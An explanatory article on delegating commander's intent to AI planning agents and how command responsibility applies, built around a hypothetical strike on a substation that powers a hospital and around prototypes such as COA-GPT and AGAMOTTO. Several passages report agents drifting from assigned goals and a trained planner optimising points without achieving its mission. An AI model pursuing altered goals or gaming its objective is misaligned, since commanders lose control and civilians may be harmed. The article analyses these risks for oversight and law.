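# Delegating commander's intent to AI planning agents and the limits of command responsibility

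## Mission command, AI planning agents and command responsibility in brief

In mission command, a superior states the goal and the reason for it, and subordinates choose the method. An AI planning agent receives an objective, devises courses of action and may also issue tasks to carry them out. A course of action is an option for accomplishing a mission that specifies who does what, where and when. Armed forces have begun to give these agents objectives in much the same form that a commander would use for a subordinate officer.

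Command responsibility, also known as superior responsibility, is the criminal liability of a superior for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Courts and treaty drafters built it around human subordinates, who can commit crimes and go to prison for them. It is disputed whether the doctrine can cover a plan that no human designed. If it cannot, and no other rule applies, there may be a responsibility gap, in which someone has done or suffered a wrong but nobody can fairly be held responsible.

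### Mission command

The practice has Prussian roots. Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstädt in October 1806, and the reforms that followed included directive command. Harvard writes in *Airmen and Mission Command* that the commander of an army explained the general intent to the divisional commanders and left the details of each division's action to them. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the Prussian general staff from 1857, took the idea further. According to the historical sketch in the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), he believed that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force, so commanders should issue only the most essential orders. He also thought that constant intervention from above did harm because commanders took on other people's work and ended up with more than one person could do. The German army wrote the method,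 known in German as *Auftragstaktik* (roughly "mission tactics"), into its regulations in 1888.

Technology was part of the reason. Nineteenth-century armies moved faster and over longer distances than before, so a central headquarters could no longer direct a battle as it happened. In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Andrew Hill, a professor at the US Army War College, and Heath Niemi, an army colonel who graduated from it, conclude from this history that delegation suited an age of poor communications and is one way to command among several. They would give each decision to whoever understands the situation best, whether a battalion commander at the front or a staff officer far away.

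An exchange of letters from the American Civil War illustrates the method. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant told William T. Sherman to move against Joseph Johnston's army, break it up, and get as far as possible into the enemy's interior, damaging its war resources. "I do not propose to lay down for you a plan of campaign," Grant wrote, but he asked to see Sherman's plan as early as possible. In a reply dated six days after Grant's letter, Sherman set out his plan and restated its purpose, which was to keep Johnston so busy that he could send no troops against the other Union armies. Grant could therefore check that Sherman had understood the purpose of the campaign before anyone marched.

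Current definitions keep the same division of labour. The US Army defines mission command as its approach to command and control that empowers subordinates to make decisions and decentralises execution as far as suits the situation. It names seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The army now uses the term more narrowly than it once did. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, the army's announcement of the new edition, that the army had been using the term for a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it, which had caused confusion. The shortest version is in the US Air Force's *Mission Command* (2023), where commanders direct "what" and "why", and subordinate commanders devise "how".

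NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes mission command as centralised *planning* with decentralised execution, while its *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) describes it as centralised *intent* with decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article on AI and mission command, contains a criticism of the first wording. If headquarters does the planning and delegates only the execution, the idea is empty, since even the rigid Russian style of command leaves execution to subordinates. In the older Prussian understanding, subordinates do the planning as well. The second wording is the relevant one here because commanders delegate planning when they use an AI planning agent.

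Under US Army doctrine, commanders can delegate authority but not responsibility, and they remain solely responsible and accountable for what their subordinates do. Under NATO doctrine, commanders also retain responsibility for their subordinates' actions. Within the service, a commander answers to higher commanders for whatever the unit does, and may lose the command over it even if nobody broke the law. Criminal responsibility is much narrower because a prosecutor has to prove each element of an offence, so a commander who is responsible under doctrine may not be criminally liable.

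### From intent to a course of action

Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and the end state the commander wants. In the US Army it may have three components:

- the purpose, meaning the broader reason for the operation in relation to what the higher commander is trying to do;
- the key tasks, meaning the significant activities that the force as a whole must perform, such as controlling a piece of terrain;
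- the end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation ends, for the friendly force, the enemy, the terrain and the civilian surroundings.

Commanders are supposed to write their intent personally, deliver it face to face where they can, and keep it to about a paragraph so that soldiers two levels down can remember it. The intent drives the development of courses of action during planning and sets the limits within which subordinates may improvise during execution. NATO describes intent similarly, in terms of purpose and objectives, and adds that it should respect applicable law and include a clear statement on protecting the civilian population.

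A paragraph is enough to convey a commander's intent only because its readers already share a great deal of understanding with the commander. The US Army says this understanding comes partly from common training, doctrine and professional language, and warns that it takes time to build and does not last by itself. A machine does not have this background in the way an officer does, so a commander may have to tell it things that no officer would need to be told.

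The staff then turns the intent into options. In the procedure that NATO sets out, a planning group splits into teams, which sketch tentative courses of action. NATO encourages originality at this point, since it wants the least predictable options that are still feasible. Each sketch must pass five tests:

- *Feasibility*: do time, space and resources allow it?
- *Acceptability*: are the likely gains worth the costs, including casualties, collateral effects and the impact on society?
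- *Completeness and compliance*: does it answer who, what, when, where, why and to some extent how, and does it follow allied doctrine?
- *Exclusivity*: does it differ enough from the other options to give the commander a real choice?
- *Suitability*: does it accomplish the mission and follow the commander's guidance?

The staff repairs or drops any option that fails one of these criteria. Lawfulness is not listed by name, but it enters through the intent, the collateral effects counted under acceptability, and the rules of engagement that the staff requests with the plan.

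The commander sees the surviving sketches early and can strike some out or add others. Staff officers then wargame each option against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses, in cycles of action, reaction and counter-action. NATO treats the results as data points about risk and opportunity that neither validate an option nor rule it out. Finally, the staff compares the options against criteria the commander has set and recommends one. The commander may accept it, amend it, merge it with another or ask the staff for a new one.

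So even with an entirely human staff, the commander usually chooses among options other people built, based on forecasts other people made. If those people left something out at the start, comparing the options at the end may not reveal it.

### AI planning agents and autonomous weapons

Software has long supported parts of this procedure. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* covers tools for simulation, analysis and wargaming, which can quantify risks and work through more scenarios in less time than a staff can. It also warns that the line between supporting a decision and automating it blurs as confidence in the tools grows. An AI planning agent automates more of the process. It receives the objective and produces the courses of action itself, estimating what each would achieve and the losses and resources it would involve. Some agents can also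 issue the tasks.

"Agent" here is an engineering term for software that pursues an objective through a series of steps. It does not mean a moral agent, a being that can understand reasons for and against an act and can fairly be blamed for it. People do confuse the two meanings. In *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), the international lawyer Alessandra Spadaro cites a study of military and civilian personnel at the Dutch Ministry of Defence, who tended to attribute more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. Spadaro points out that this perception does not make the weapon legally equal to a soldier.

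An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by Spadaro, defines autonomy as a system's ability "to act without direct human intervention" and treats it as a matter of degree. A planning agent can have considerable autonomy in this sense without attacking any target. It produces a plan, such as a sequence of actions, a timetable or a list of tasks, which people, machines or both may carry out. A brigade could execute an AI-designed plan with rifles and hand-laid explosives, and an autonomous weapon could operate within a plan written entirely by people.

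Where people carry out the plan, or approve it first, at least one human decision comes between the agent's output and any harm. This creates a chance to catch an error, but it also means that several people have each contributed to the harm, possibly without any of them seeing the whole. Much of the legal argument about command responsibility and AI, including Spadaro's, concerns weapons. Before applying it to plans, we need to check whether it still holds when a human decision comes in between.

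### The rules of attack and the two parts of a crime

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how belligerents fight. Three of its rules apply to any plan of attack. Their main treaty text is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

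*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A bridge or an electricity substation can meet that test.

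*Proportionality* is the rule against attacks that an attacker should expect to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Both the harm and the advantage are forecasts, so an attack may be unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody, or lawful even if it killed many people in a way nobody could have foreseen.

*Precautions* are duties of care before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that keep civilian harm to a minimum, and they must not launch an attack that would break the proportionality rule. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57 of the Protocol also requires the attacker to select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. This requirement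 applies fairly directly to a staff choosing from a table of options.

Breaking one of these rules is not automatically a crime. A crime requires both an act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), the mental state, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, specified for that crime. The treaty that founded the International Criminal Court (ICC) sets a high bar on both for disproportionate attacks, since it defines the war crime as intentionally launching an attack in the knowledge that it will cause civilian harm *clearly* excessive in relation to the overall military advantage anticipated. An officer who launches the same attack in honest ignorance of its effects commits the act but lacks the required knowledge. William Boothby, a former senior legal officer of the Royal Air Force, stresses this mental element in the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Yoram Dinstein* (2024). He recalls Dinstein's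 remark that what counts is what the commander glimpses through the fog of war at the time, and that the ICC's founding treaty recognises mistake of fact as a defence.

### Command responsibility from Yamashita to the Rome Statute

The modern doctrine of command responsibility starts with the case of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese army in the Philippines from October 1944. While American forces were retaking the islands, Japanese troops killed very large numbers of civilians and prisoners, many of them in Manila. A US military commission tried Yamashita for failing to control his troops, not for ordering the killings, and sentenced him to death in December 1945. The US Supreme Court declined to intervene in February 1946, and he was hanged that month. Chief Justice Harlan Stone wrote for the majority that the law of war requires a commander to take the measures within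 his power to control his troops and prevent violations. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, objecting that the charge did not allege that Yamashita knew of the crimes and that the American offensive had itself wrecked his communications and his control over his forces.

Murphy's objection has shaped the law since, because the later texts all tie liability to some form of knowledge or failure to know. According to Spadaro, Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I gave the doctrine its first basis in an international treaty. Under Article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors who knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that the subordinate was committing it or was going to, and who did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it. Article 87 sets out the duties behind that liability. States must require commanders to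 prevent breaches by members of the armed forces under their command "and other persons under their control", to suppress breaches where necessary and to report them. States must also require commanders to make sure their troops know the law, and to act when they learn that a breach is coming or has happened.

The Protocol lays obligations on states. Individual criminal liability came with the statutes of the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and then with Article 28 of the ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute's *Responsibility of commanders and other superiors*. The article has one branch for military commanders and another for other superiors, such as civilian officials. Knowledge is harder to prove against the civilians: they must have known, or have consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes, and it is not enough that they should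 have known. For a military commander the elements are these:

1. *A superior and subordinates.* The commander had effective control over the forces concerned. Effective control is the material ability to prevent or punish a subordinate's crimes, and it makes someone a superior in law.
2. *An underlying crime.* Those forces committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction, and the superior's liability depends on it.
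3. *Knowledge.* The commander knew that the forces were committing the crimes or were about to, or should have known it in the circumstances of the time.
4. *Failure to act.* The commander did not take every necessary and reasonable step available to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities that could investigate and prosecute.
5. *A link.* The crimes were a result of the commander's failure to exercise proper control over the forces.

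Spadaro identifies three basic elements common to all the treaty definitions (relationship, knowledge and failure to act) and treats the underlying crime as a further condition. The Rome Statute explicitly links the failure to act to the crime, while the text of Article 86 does not.

Lawyers disagree about what a convicted superior is guilty of. Dinstein, whom Boothby follows in the Lieber Institute essay, sees the core as the commander's own dereliction of duty. Dinstein relied on the 2003 *Krnojelac* case, in which judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal held that the charge concerns the superior's failure to exercise control, not the subordinates' crimes. Spadaro reports that the prevailing view among scholars and judges is now that the superior bears responsibility for the subordinates' crimes. The dispute matters in practice when a commander has been careless and it is unclear whether any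 subordinate committed a crime, though it can seem academic when a soldier has plainly committed murder.

### A hypothetical case at a river

In a hypothetical case, a brigade commander wants to delay an enemy battalion at a river for 12 hours, with few losses to the brigade, while keeping a nearby town's essential services running. The staff gives this intent to an AI planning agent, which returns three courses of action: an ambush (option A), destroying a bridge (option B) and destroying an electricity substation (option C). All three targets are military objectives, so the options do not raise a problem of distinction.

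| Option | Delay | Own casualties | Expected civilian deaths, agent's estimate | Expected civilian deaths, all effects included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ambush | 12 hours | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| B: bridge | 14 hours | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| C: substation | 20 hours | 2 | 1 | 40 |

The commander does not see the last column. The substation also powers the town's hospital and waterworks, but the agent's data omit both connections. Once a planner counts the loss of power to them, expected civilian deaths under option C rise from 1 to 40.

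On the agent's own figures, option C is best on every measure, so it would rank first however delay and casualties were weighted. All three options deliver the 12 hours the commander asked for. If that makes their military advantage similar, the Article 57 rule on choosing between targets also appears to favour the substation. On the full figures, the same rule clearly weighs against it, and option C also defeats the part of the commander's intent that concerned essential services.

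The commander approves option C, and the brigade carries it out. This example assumes that 40 civilian deaths would be clearly excessive in relation to the military advantage of the delay. That assumption does not establish what the commander, or anyone else in the brigade, knew about the hospital and the waterworks when the attack began.

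## Deciding what to delegate to a person and what to a machine

Suppose the brigade commander at the river had given the same intent to a staff captain instead of to the AI planning agent. The US Army wrote its seven principles of mission command for people like the captain, and not all of them carry over to software. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) list whether each principle applies to machines, crediting the judgments to a 2020 work by Bunker. Competence and risk acceptance are judged to apply, mutual trust is not, and the other four are marked "Yes and No". The judgment on mutual trust looks a little too harsh, and the one on risk acceptance too generous.

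### The seven principles, with a captain and with an agent

Commanders decide how much to delegate to subordinates by assessing their competence. Officers build competence through training, education and successive postings, and those who have mastered difficult skills usually have the easier ones too. A captain who can plan the defence of a river can almost certainly read a map. The abilities of AI agents are much less even. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, cites an example from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in six attempts out of six, but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. So a commander cannot assume that an agent that handles the hard parts of a plan well will get the easy parts right. Nichols, a cyber officer in the US Air Force, would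 certify agents for particular tasks and include the results in the military's existing readiness assessments. US Army Cyber Command, which operates and defends the army's networks, gives each agent the same work role as a human and trains it for that role, according to Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*.

The commander trusts the captain's judgement, and the captain trusts the commander to stand by a reasonable decision that turns out badly. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a commander can gain confidence in how a machine behaves, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. This is the smaller loss, because armies want subordinates to trust their superiors partly because officers who fear blame tend to wait for instructions, and an agent has no career to protect. The greater loss is trust based on character and commitment, which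 the US Army expects as well as professional skill. Soldiers judge these qualities by watching how people behave under shared hardship. A captain who may have to lead the ambush in option A also has a strong reason to get its casualty estimate right.

A commander who doubts one captain can ask another, but a second agent running the same model on the same data gives a much less independent opinion. In the river example, ten such agents would probably all recommend the substation. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this problem "algorithmic monoculture", in which a force that relies on similar systems loses the variety of minds that would let somebody see what the shared model misses.

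Shared understanding would give the captain a fair chance of seeing the problem. An officer who had just heard that the town's essential services must keep running would probably ask what a substation on the target list supplied, even if no database recorded the answer. The captain might then call the brigade's engineer, trace the power lines on a map and ask how long the hospital's generators could run. The captain would probably also ask whether anyone needs 20 hours of delay when the commander asked for 12. None of this is certain, since a tired captain could also overlook the hospital.

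An agent built on a language model has access to the general fact that hospitals need electricity, but it is hard to get that fact into the calculation when the data omit the connection, as at the river. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, think a soldier could express intent to a machine, such as an autonomous swarm, if the soldier and the algorithm shared a set of contextual reference points. They want the army to build a "living inventory" of these from its exercises and training. This might help with tactics, but Hepworth and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on whether shared understanding can extend from technical matters to ethical ones, and keeping a hospital's power on is partly an ethical matter.

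Software can handle the words of a commander's intent comparatively easily. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes how a system could extract the higher commander's intent and the specified tasks from an order by analysing its text. It also describes other tasks that commanders infer by their own judgement because the mission needs them. At the river, finding out what the town's essential services depend on is an inferred task. A commander would not normally write it down because a competent captain would work it out.

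Mission orders make this problem worse because they are brief on purpose. The US Army tells commanders never to repeat standard procedure or common knowledge in the force when they write an order. This saves time with a captain, but an agent may have no other source for what the commander left out. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) also notes that the boundaries of an AI agent's authorisation often remain ambiguous when people delegate high-level goals to it. A captain unsure whether the mission allowed the brigade to cut off a town's electricity would ask.

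Disciplined initiative is a duty in the US Army. Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer suits the situation, then act within the commander's intent and report when they can. The army's example is the invasion of Sicily in July 1943, when high winds scattered 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. They could no longer follow the plan, but they still knew the purpose of the landing. Small groups attacked whatever enemy positions and communication lines they found, and German reports overstated their numbers by as much as tenfold.

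Agents can also change course without instructions. Richard and colleagues describe systems that adjust their priorities as the context changes, and warn that the new goals may diverge from the assigned ones. Headquarters may be unable at first to distinguish useful initiative from drift away from the mission. The army's usual safeguard is to have subordinates report what they intend to do, then proceed unless the commander forbids it. With agents, this works only if the reports arrive slowly enough for a person to read them.

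Hepworth and colleagues consider the last principle, risk acceptance, well suited to machines, which can quantify a risk and settle on a course of action. But quantifying a risk is different from accepting it. The US Army distinguishes accepting risk, which means making a reasonable estimate and judging that the benefit is worth the danger, from gambling, which means risking the force without a reasonable level of information about the outcome. At the river, the agent's estimate of one civilian death makes option C look like a calculated risk, although nobody has checked what else the substation supplies. A captain might have pointed this out, and designers could make an agent report such gaps too. The decision to go ahead would still belong to the commander, because the agent has nothing to lose.

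### Refusing an order and answering for one

All seven principles assume that a subordinate is a person with a conscience and a legal position of their own. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, for example, someone who commits a crime under orders can use the order as a defence only if they were legally obliged to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. This gives soldiers a strong reason to refuse unlawful orders, because obedience may not keep them out of prison, though Article 33 does not itself require them to disobey. The International Committee of the Red Cross states in its study of customary law that every combatant must disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

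This check would have been little help at the river. An order to destroy a substation is not manifestly unlawful in the way an order to shoot prisoners is, because a substation can be a legitimate target and nobody has mentioned the consequences that make this strike a problem. A captain who received option C as an order would have no obvious reason to refuse it. The captain's best chance to prevent the 40 deaths would be to ask what the substation powers, since refusal becomes a real possibility only once somebody has the answer.

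AI agents can also refuse instructions, because developers train many models to decline certain requests. But the developer, or whoever commissions the system, decides in advance what it should decline, whereas a soldier can object to something that no superior thought of. Article 33 relies on the threat of punishment, which can deter a person but not software. The agent would also have to recognise an unlawful order, and even experienced lawyers can disagree about whether an attack is disproportionate.

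Mission command also assumes that subordinates can answer for what they did, and the US Army holds them accountable to their commander for how they use delegated authority. If a captain had left the hospital out of the plan, the commander could demand an explanation and then retrain the captain, remove them from the post or start disciplinary proceedings. Knowing this gives the captain a reason to be careful when drafting the plan. If an agent made the same mistake, the commander could withdraw it from service and have engineers look for the fault. The engineers may well correct it, perhaps in every copy at once, but that would not make the agent answer for the mistake.

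### Agents as subordinates or as tools

Nichols accepts all of this and still argues that armed forces should command agents as subordinates, because "use" is a word for tools and encourages people to overlook the authority they are handing over. Answerability goes with authority when a commander delegates to a person, but not when agents pass tasks down to other agents. The commander who fielded the agents therefore has to answer for what they do, including for taskings that no human wrote. Nichols says he wants to prevent humans from hiding behind what their agents did, not to dignify the agents.

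Nichols proposes pilot programmes in which about half a dozen officers would each command a unit of agents for a year, on real missions, with a human staff of ten. The staff would include a technical certifying officer, a lawyer who sets authorities and boundaries before each mission, and five noncommissioned officers who turn the commander's intent into standards. Each unit would record its model versions, mission orders, agent taskings and human interventions. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and could move on only to other non-kinetic work, meaning work that involves no physical attack. Nichols's own experience comes from running dozens of agents as a hobby, in his basement in Maryland, to find underpriced computer hardware, and he concedes that this does not translate to a fight.

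Hepworth and colleagues reach a similar position on practical grounds. They want to replace the more familiar idea of meaningful human control, in which a person supervises a system and can intervene, with "meaningful human command", in which the commander sets the intent and the machine acts within it. An enemy can jam the link that supervision needs, and constant supervision gives up the speed that made the machine attractive.

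Others insist that agents are tools. A US Army reading list on AI and mission command summarises a 2024 study by Majors Minnenne Holloway and Bridget Pantaleon, who interpret mission command as requiring strict human oversight and hold that AI should add to human judgement and never replace it. The same list includes a 2024 thesis by Dash Dalrymple, which argues that human subordinates act as a moral check because they can refuse an unethical order, and that a force may lose this check if it delegates decisions to AI. Dalrymple adds that AI cannot comprehend subjective principles such as military necessity and proportionality, and recommends conservative ethical rules for the software and formal ethical training for its operators.

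Although the two sides use different words for the agents, both hold that a human answers for what an agent does, and neither would let an agent decide on its own to destroy a substation. Nichols is right that "tool" is a poor description of software that issues orders, and the records he wants would be useful whatever the agents are called. But he goes too far when he writes that subordinates, "human or agentic", can break rules in the sense that respect for a chain of command requires. An agent may depart from its instructions without understanding any reason for or against doing so. Calling it a "subordinate" can therefore suggest a moral check that is not there. The word also has a meaning in criminal law, which an army cannot change by using the word differently.

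The obvious reply to Dalrymple is that human subordinates are an unreliable check too. They misunderstand what their superiors want, and sometimes the idea of mission command itself. According to Joint Base Langley-Eustis, General Stephen Townsend said that many in the army found the concept "confusing or insincere". Subordinates also obey unlawful orders. At My Lai in March 1968, American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers, and Lieutenant William Calley said in his defence that he had been following orders. A few soldiers refused to fire, but the killing continued.

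This reply shows that agents should be compared with real officers rather than ideal ones, but losing the human check could still do harm. People vary, so an unlawful order that passes through many people is more likely to reach someone who objects, as a few men did even at My Lai. Copies of one agent are likely to share their faults. Nichols himself points out that one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others, while an agent's can, because each may run on the same model. This uniformity would be an advantage if engineers could make agents refuse the right orders, since an agent does not fear its superiors or go along with its friends. That would be hard for orders like the one at the river, where the illegality depends on facts the agent does not have.

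### The Pentagon's view of "imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy under which the department is to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). Alignment is the match between what an AI system does and what people want it to do. Agent Network, one of the strategy's seven leading projects, develops agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps that end in a strike. Richard and colleagues report that the department launched Agent Network in June to present commanders with options, and promised rigorous testing and oversight.

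The strategy makes that promise harder to keep. It lists test and evaluation among the areas where the Department of War must remove "blockers", and it creates a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. The department also wants the latest models in service within 30 days of public release. A brigade commander might spend months learning where an agent tends to go wrong and then have it replaced with a different one.

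There is a case for hurrying, because soldiers may die if the enemy reaches the river before the brigade has a plan, and the US Army warns that waiting for perfect intelligence can increase risk. But under army doctrine, commanders weigh risk in a particular operation, with some knowledge of the likely outcome. The strategy sets the balance in advance for the whole department, including for uses that nobody has tried. Higher commanders are also expected to identify and reduce risks, including ethical ones, as far as possible before they pass a task down. Fielding a poorly understood agent instead passes the risk to the brigade commander, who stays responsible for the result.

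It also matters who bears the risk. A commander has wide discretion to accept danger to the brigade for a military benefit, but the rules on proportionality and precautions govern danger to the townspeople, and a Pentagon board cannot waive them. A misaligned planning agent can increase both kinds of danger, so a general willingness to accept imperfect alignment does not determine how much is acceptable at the river.

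Inkstick's essay *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the department measures success by how fast it adopts new technology, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, since the strategy also calls for measures of mission impact, but speed is clearly its main priority. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes two later presidential directives, issued in June, as signs of a more cautious approach, although faster adoption is still a stated aim of both. According to Nichols, a national security memorandum that month ordered a rewrite of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons so that such systems "respect the chain of command".

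### How far to delegate

A commander can delegate part of the work to a machine. The work divides into four steps, and the case for keeping a person involved generally gets stronger with each step.

1. *Analysis.* The agent gathers and sorts information, and people decide what to do with it. The gain in speed is hard to give up. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said in October 2026 that an agent could finish in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, as Ceder reports. Staff can also check many of the results against their sources, but they are less likely to spot what is missing. The error at the river arose at this step, which looks the safest to delegate, and everything later depended on it. Richard and colleagues point out that an agent which chooses its own sources already has some power of decision, because it determines what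 information the commander has to reason with.

2. *Generating options.* The agent proposes courses of action faster than a planning team could, and nothing happens until the commander chooses one. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* that approval at the last moment comes too late, because algorithms may by then have positioned forces and prioritised targets in ways that leave little to choose from. They would build the commander's preferences into the software from the start. There is a slower cost as well. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat hold that commanders develop judgement by exercising it, so officers who rarely make a plan may become worse at judging one. A brigade could reduce both problems by having its own officers draft at least one option without the agent.

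3. *Issuing tasks.* The agent turns the chosen plan into instructions and revises them as the situation changes. This keeps a force moving when headquarters is slow or out of contact. In Terrill (2026), *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*, the chief executive of the startup Rivet imagines a soldier commanding an agent that in turn commands robots and drones. The commander would then answer for orders that no human had written or perhaps even read. A good deal depends on who receives them. A sergeant with orders to blow up the substation can ask what it powers, but a drone with the same task may simply carry it out. Soldiers may not welcome orders from a machine, either. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed the machines than in teams where machines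 directed the humans. At Army Cyber Command, a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised, and Eubank said in October that all work still had a human in the loop.

4. *Execution.* Machines carry out the tasks with no further human decision. The argument for this is speed, together with the ease of jamming any link back to a person. Lacey (2026), in *Humanity’s Last Order*, predicts that armed forces will lose if they insist on keeping humans in the loop, where they approve actions, or even on the loop, where they watch and can step in. His prediction assumes AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Against it, execution by machine removes the last person who might notice the line running to the hospital, and withdrawing the agent afterwards does not bring the power back. The objection is much weaker for tasks that do no damage and are easy to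 reverse, such as moving a reconnaissance drone to the far bank.

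## Stating the objective so that an AI planner can use it

A commander's intent is a paragraph of prose, and a planning agent has to turn it into things that software can count or check, such as hours of delay, units lost or places to avoid. Three research projects describe this conversion in some detail. COA-GPT is a 2024 prototype from the US Army Research Laboratory. In April 2026, Ji-il Park of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense and two colleagues published a design for a complete system. The Army Cyber Institute at West Point described AGAMOTTO, a prototype for leaders of small units, in 2026.

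### What goes into the planner

In *COA-GPT*, Goecks and Waytowich (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, a language model that newer ones have since surpassed. They gave it a one-sentence mission, the names and coordinates of four bridges, and the type and position of every friendly and enemy unit. In a standing set of instructions, they included excerpts from military doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence, and asked the model to explain why each option was feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others, which are four of the tests that human staffs apply. In a second version, a model that could read images also received a satellite picture with the forces marked on it.

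The mission was to cross a river by several bridges, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective on the far side. This order lacked a commander's intent in the full sense because it gave the task but not its purpose. The model could not determine whether destroying the enemy mattered for its own sake or only as a means of reaching the objective.

In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park and colleagues start from a complete operation order, from which a language model would extract the intent, tasks, constraints and end state. The system would combine these with its own continuous study of the enemy, terrain and weather. The first step of that study would include hospitals and cultural heritage sites as features of the area that may affect operations. Park and colleagues think fairly simple rules, applied to data collected beforehand, are enough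 for this step. At the river, a map that showed the hospital as a dot would be enough for this step, even if it omitted the power line from the substation.

To give AGAMOTTO its input, a squad or platoon leader draws a route and marks the enemy's expected position on a map in the Tactical Assault Kit, a planning application that US forces already use widely. The software then passes the positions and routes to a combat simulator in a standard message format, so nobody has to enter them twice. The objective goes in as a table of points. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) wrote this table for a single task, attacking an enemy squad to destroy it, partly because that task is easy to measure. An objective such as "keep the town's essential services running" would have been much harder to put in such a table.

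### How the planner generates and compares options

COA-GPT produces its options within seconds. Each has a name, a short description of the strategy and one command for every friendly unit. The command tells the unit either to move to a point and fight anything on the way, or to attack a particular enemy unit. The unit follows its command until the battle ends or a new plan arrives.

Goecks and Waytowich tested the plans in a modified version of StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, with 16 friendly units against 17 enemy units. The game's built-in AI controlled the enemy units, most of which held fixed positions at the river crossings. They compared the plans with published results from four versions of reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn as many points as possible. A human expert also played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. For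 each version of COA-GPT, they generated five plans and simulated each ten times.

The text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than all the earlier AI methods, even before human feedback. The best version, after human feedback, came within 3.4% of the expert's mean score. COA-GPT needed no simulated battles for training, while the strongest earlier method needed 112,000 and would have needed more for a new map or a different enemy.

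These results are less solid than they look because StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so 50 simulations of five plans are closer to five observations than to 50. COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while the expert lost the fewest. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this is because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the others could adjust throughout the battle. But the scoring also gave losses little weight. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed an enemy unit and was then lost still added 10 points to the total.

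| Event | Points in the COA-GPT test | Points in AGAMOTTO |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy losses | +10 per unit | +0.45 per soldier, +5 for the whole squad |
| Own losses | −10 per unit | −0.50 per soldier, −5 for the whole squad |
| Movement | +10 per unit crossing a bridge, −10 for retreating over it | +0.002 per decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy, −0.0008 per decision that takes it farther away |
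| Collision with an obstacle | none | −0.002 |
| Harm to civilians | none | none |

The software in AGAMOTTO learns from the points, whereas in the COA-GPT test they only graded plans that the model had already written. Corbett set two squads of about ten soldiers against each other in a digital copy of Razish, a mock village at an army training centre in California. He allowed six hours for an answer, since a small unit may have no longer to plan, and ran everything on one commercially available computer.

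Training finished in time, but the squad never destroyed the enemy. Its score rose, then levelled off after nearly four hours with no kills and no losses. Corbett then tried four variations. The one with the highest average score, 8.66, also had no kills. The only variation in which the squad killed anyone averaged 2.04, but the two scores are not strictly comparable because Corbett had removed some of the points for that run.

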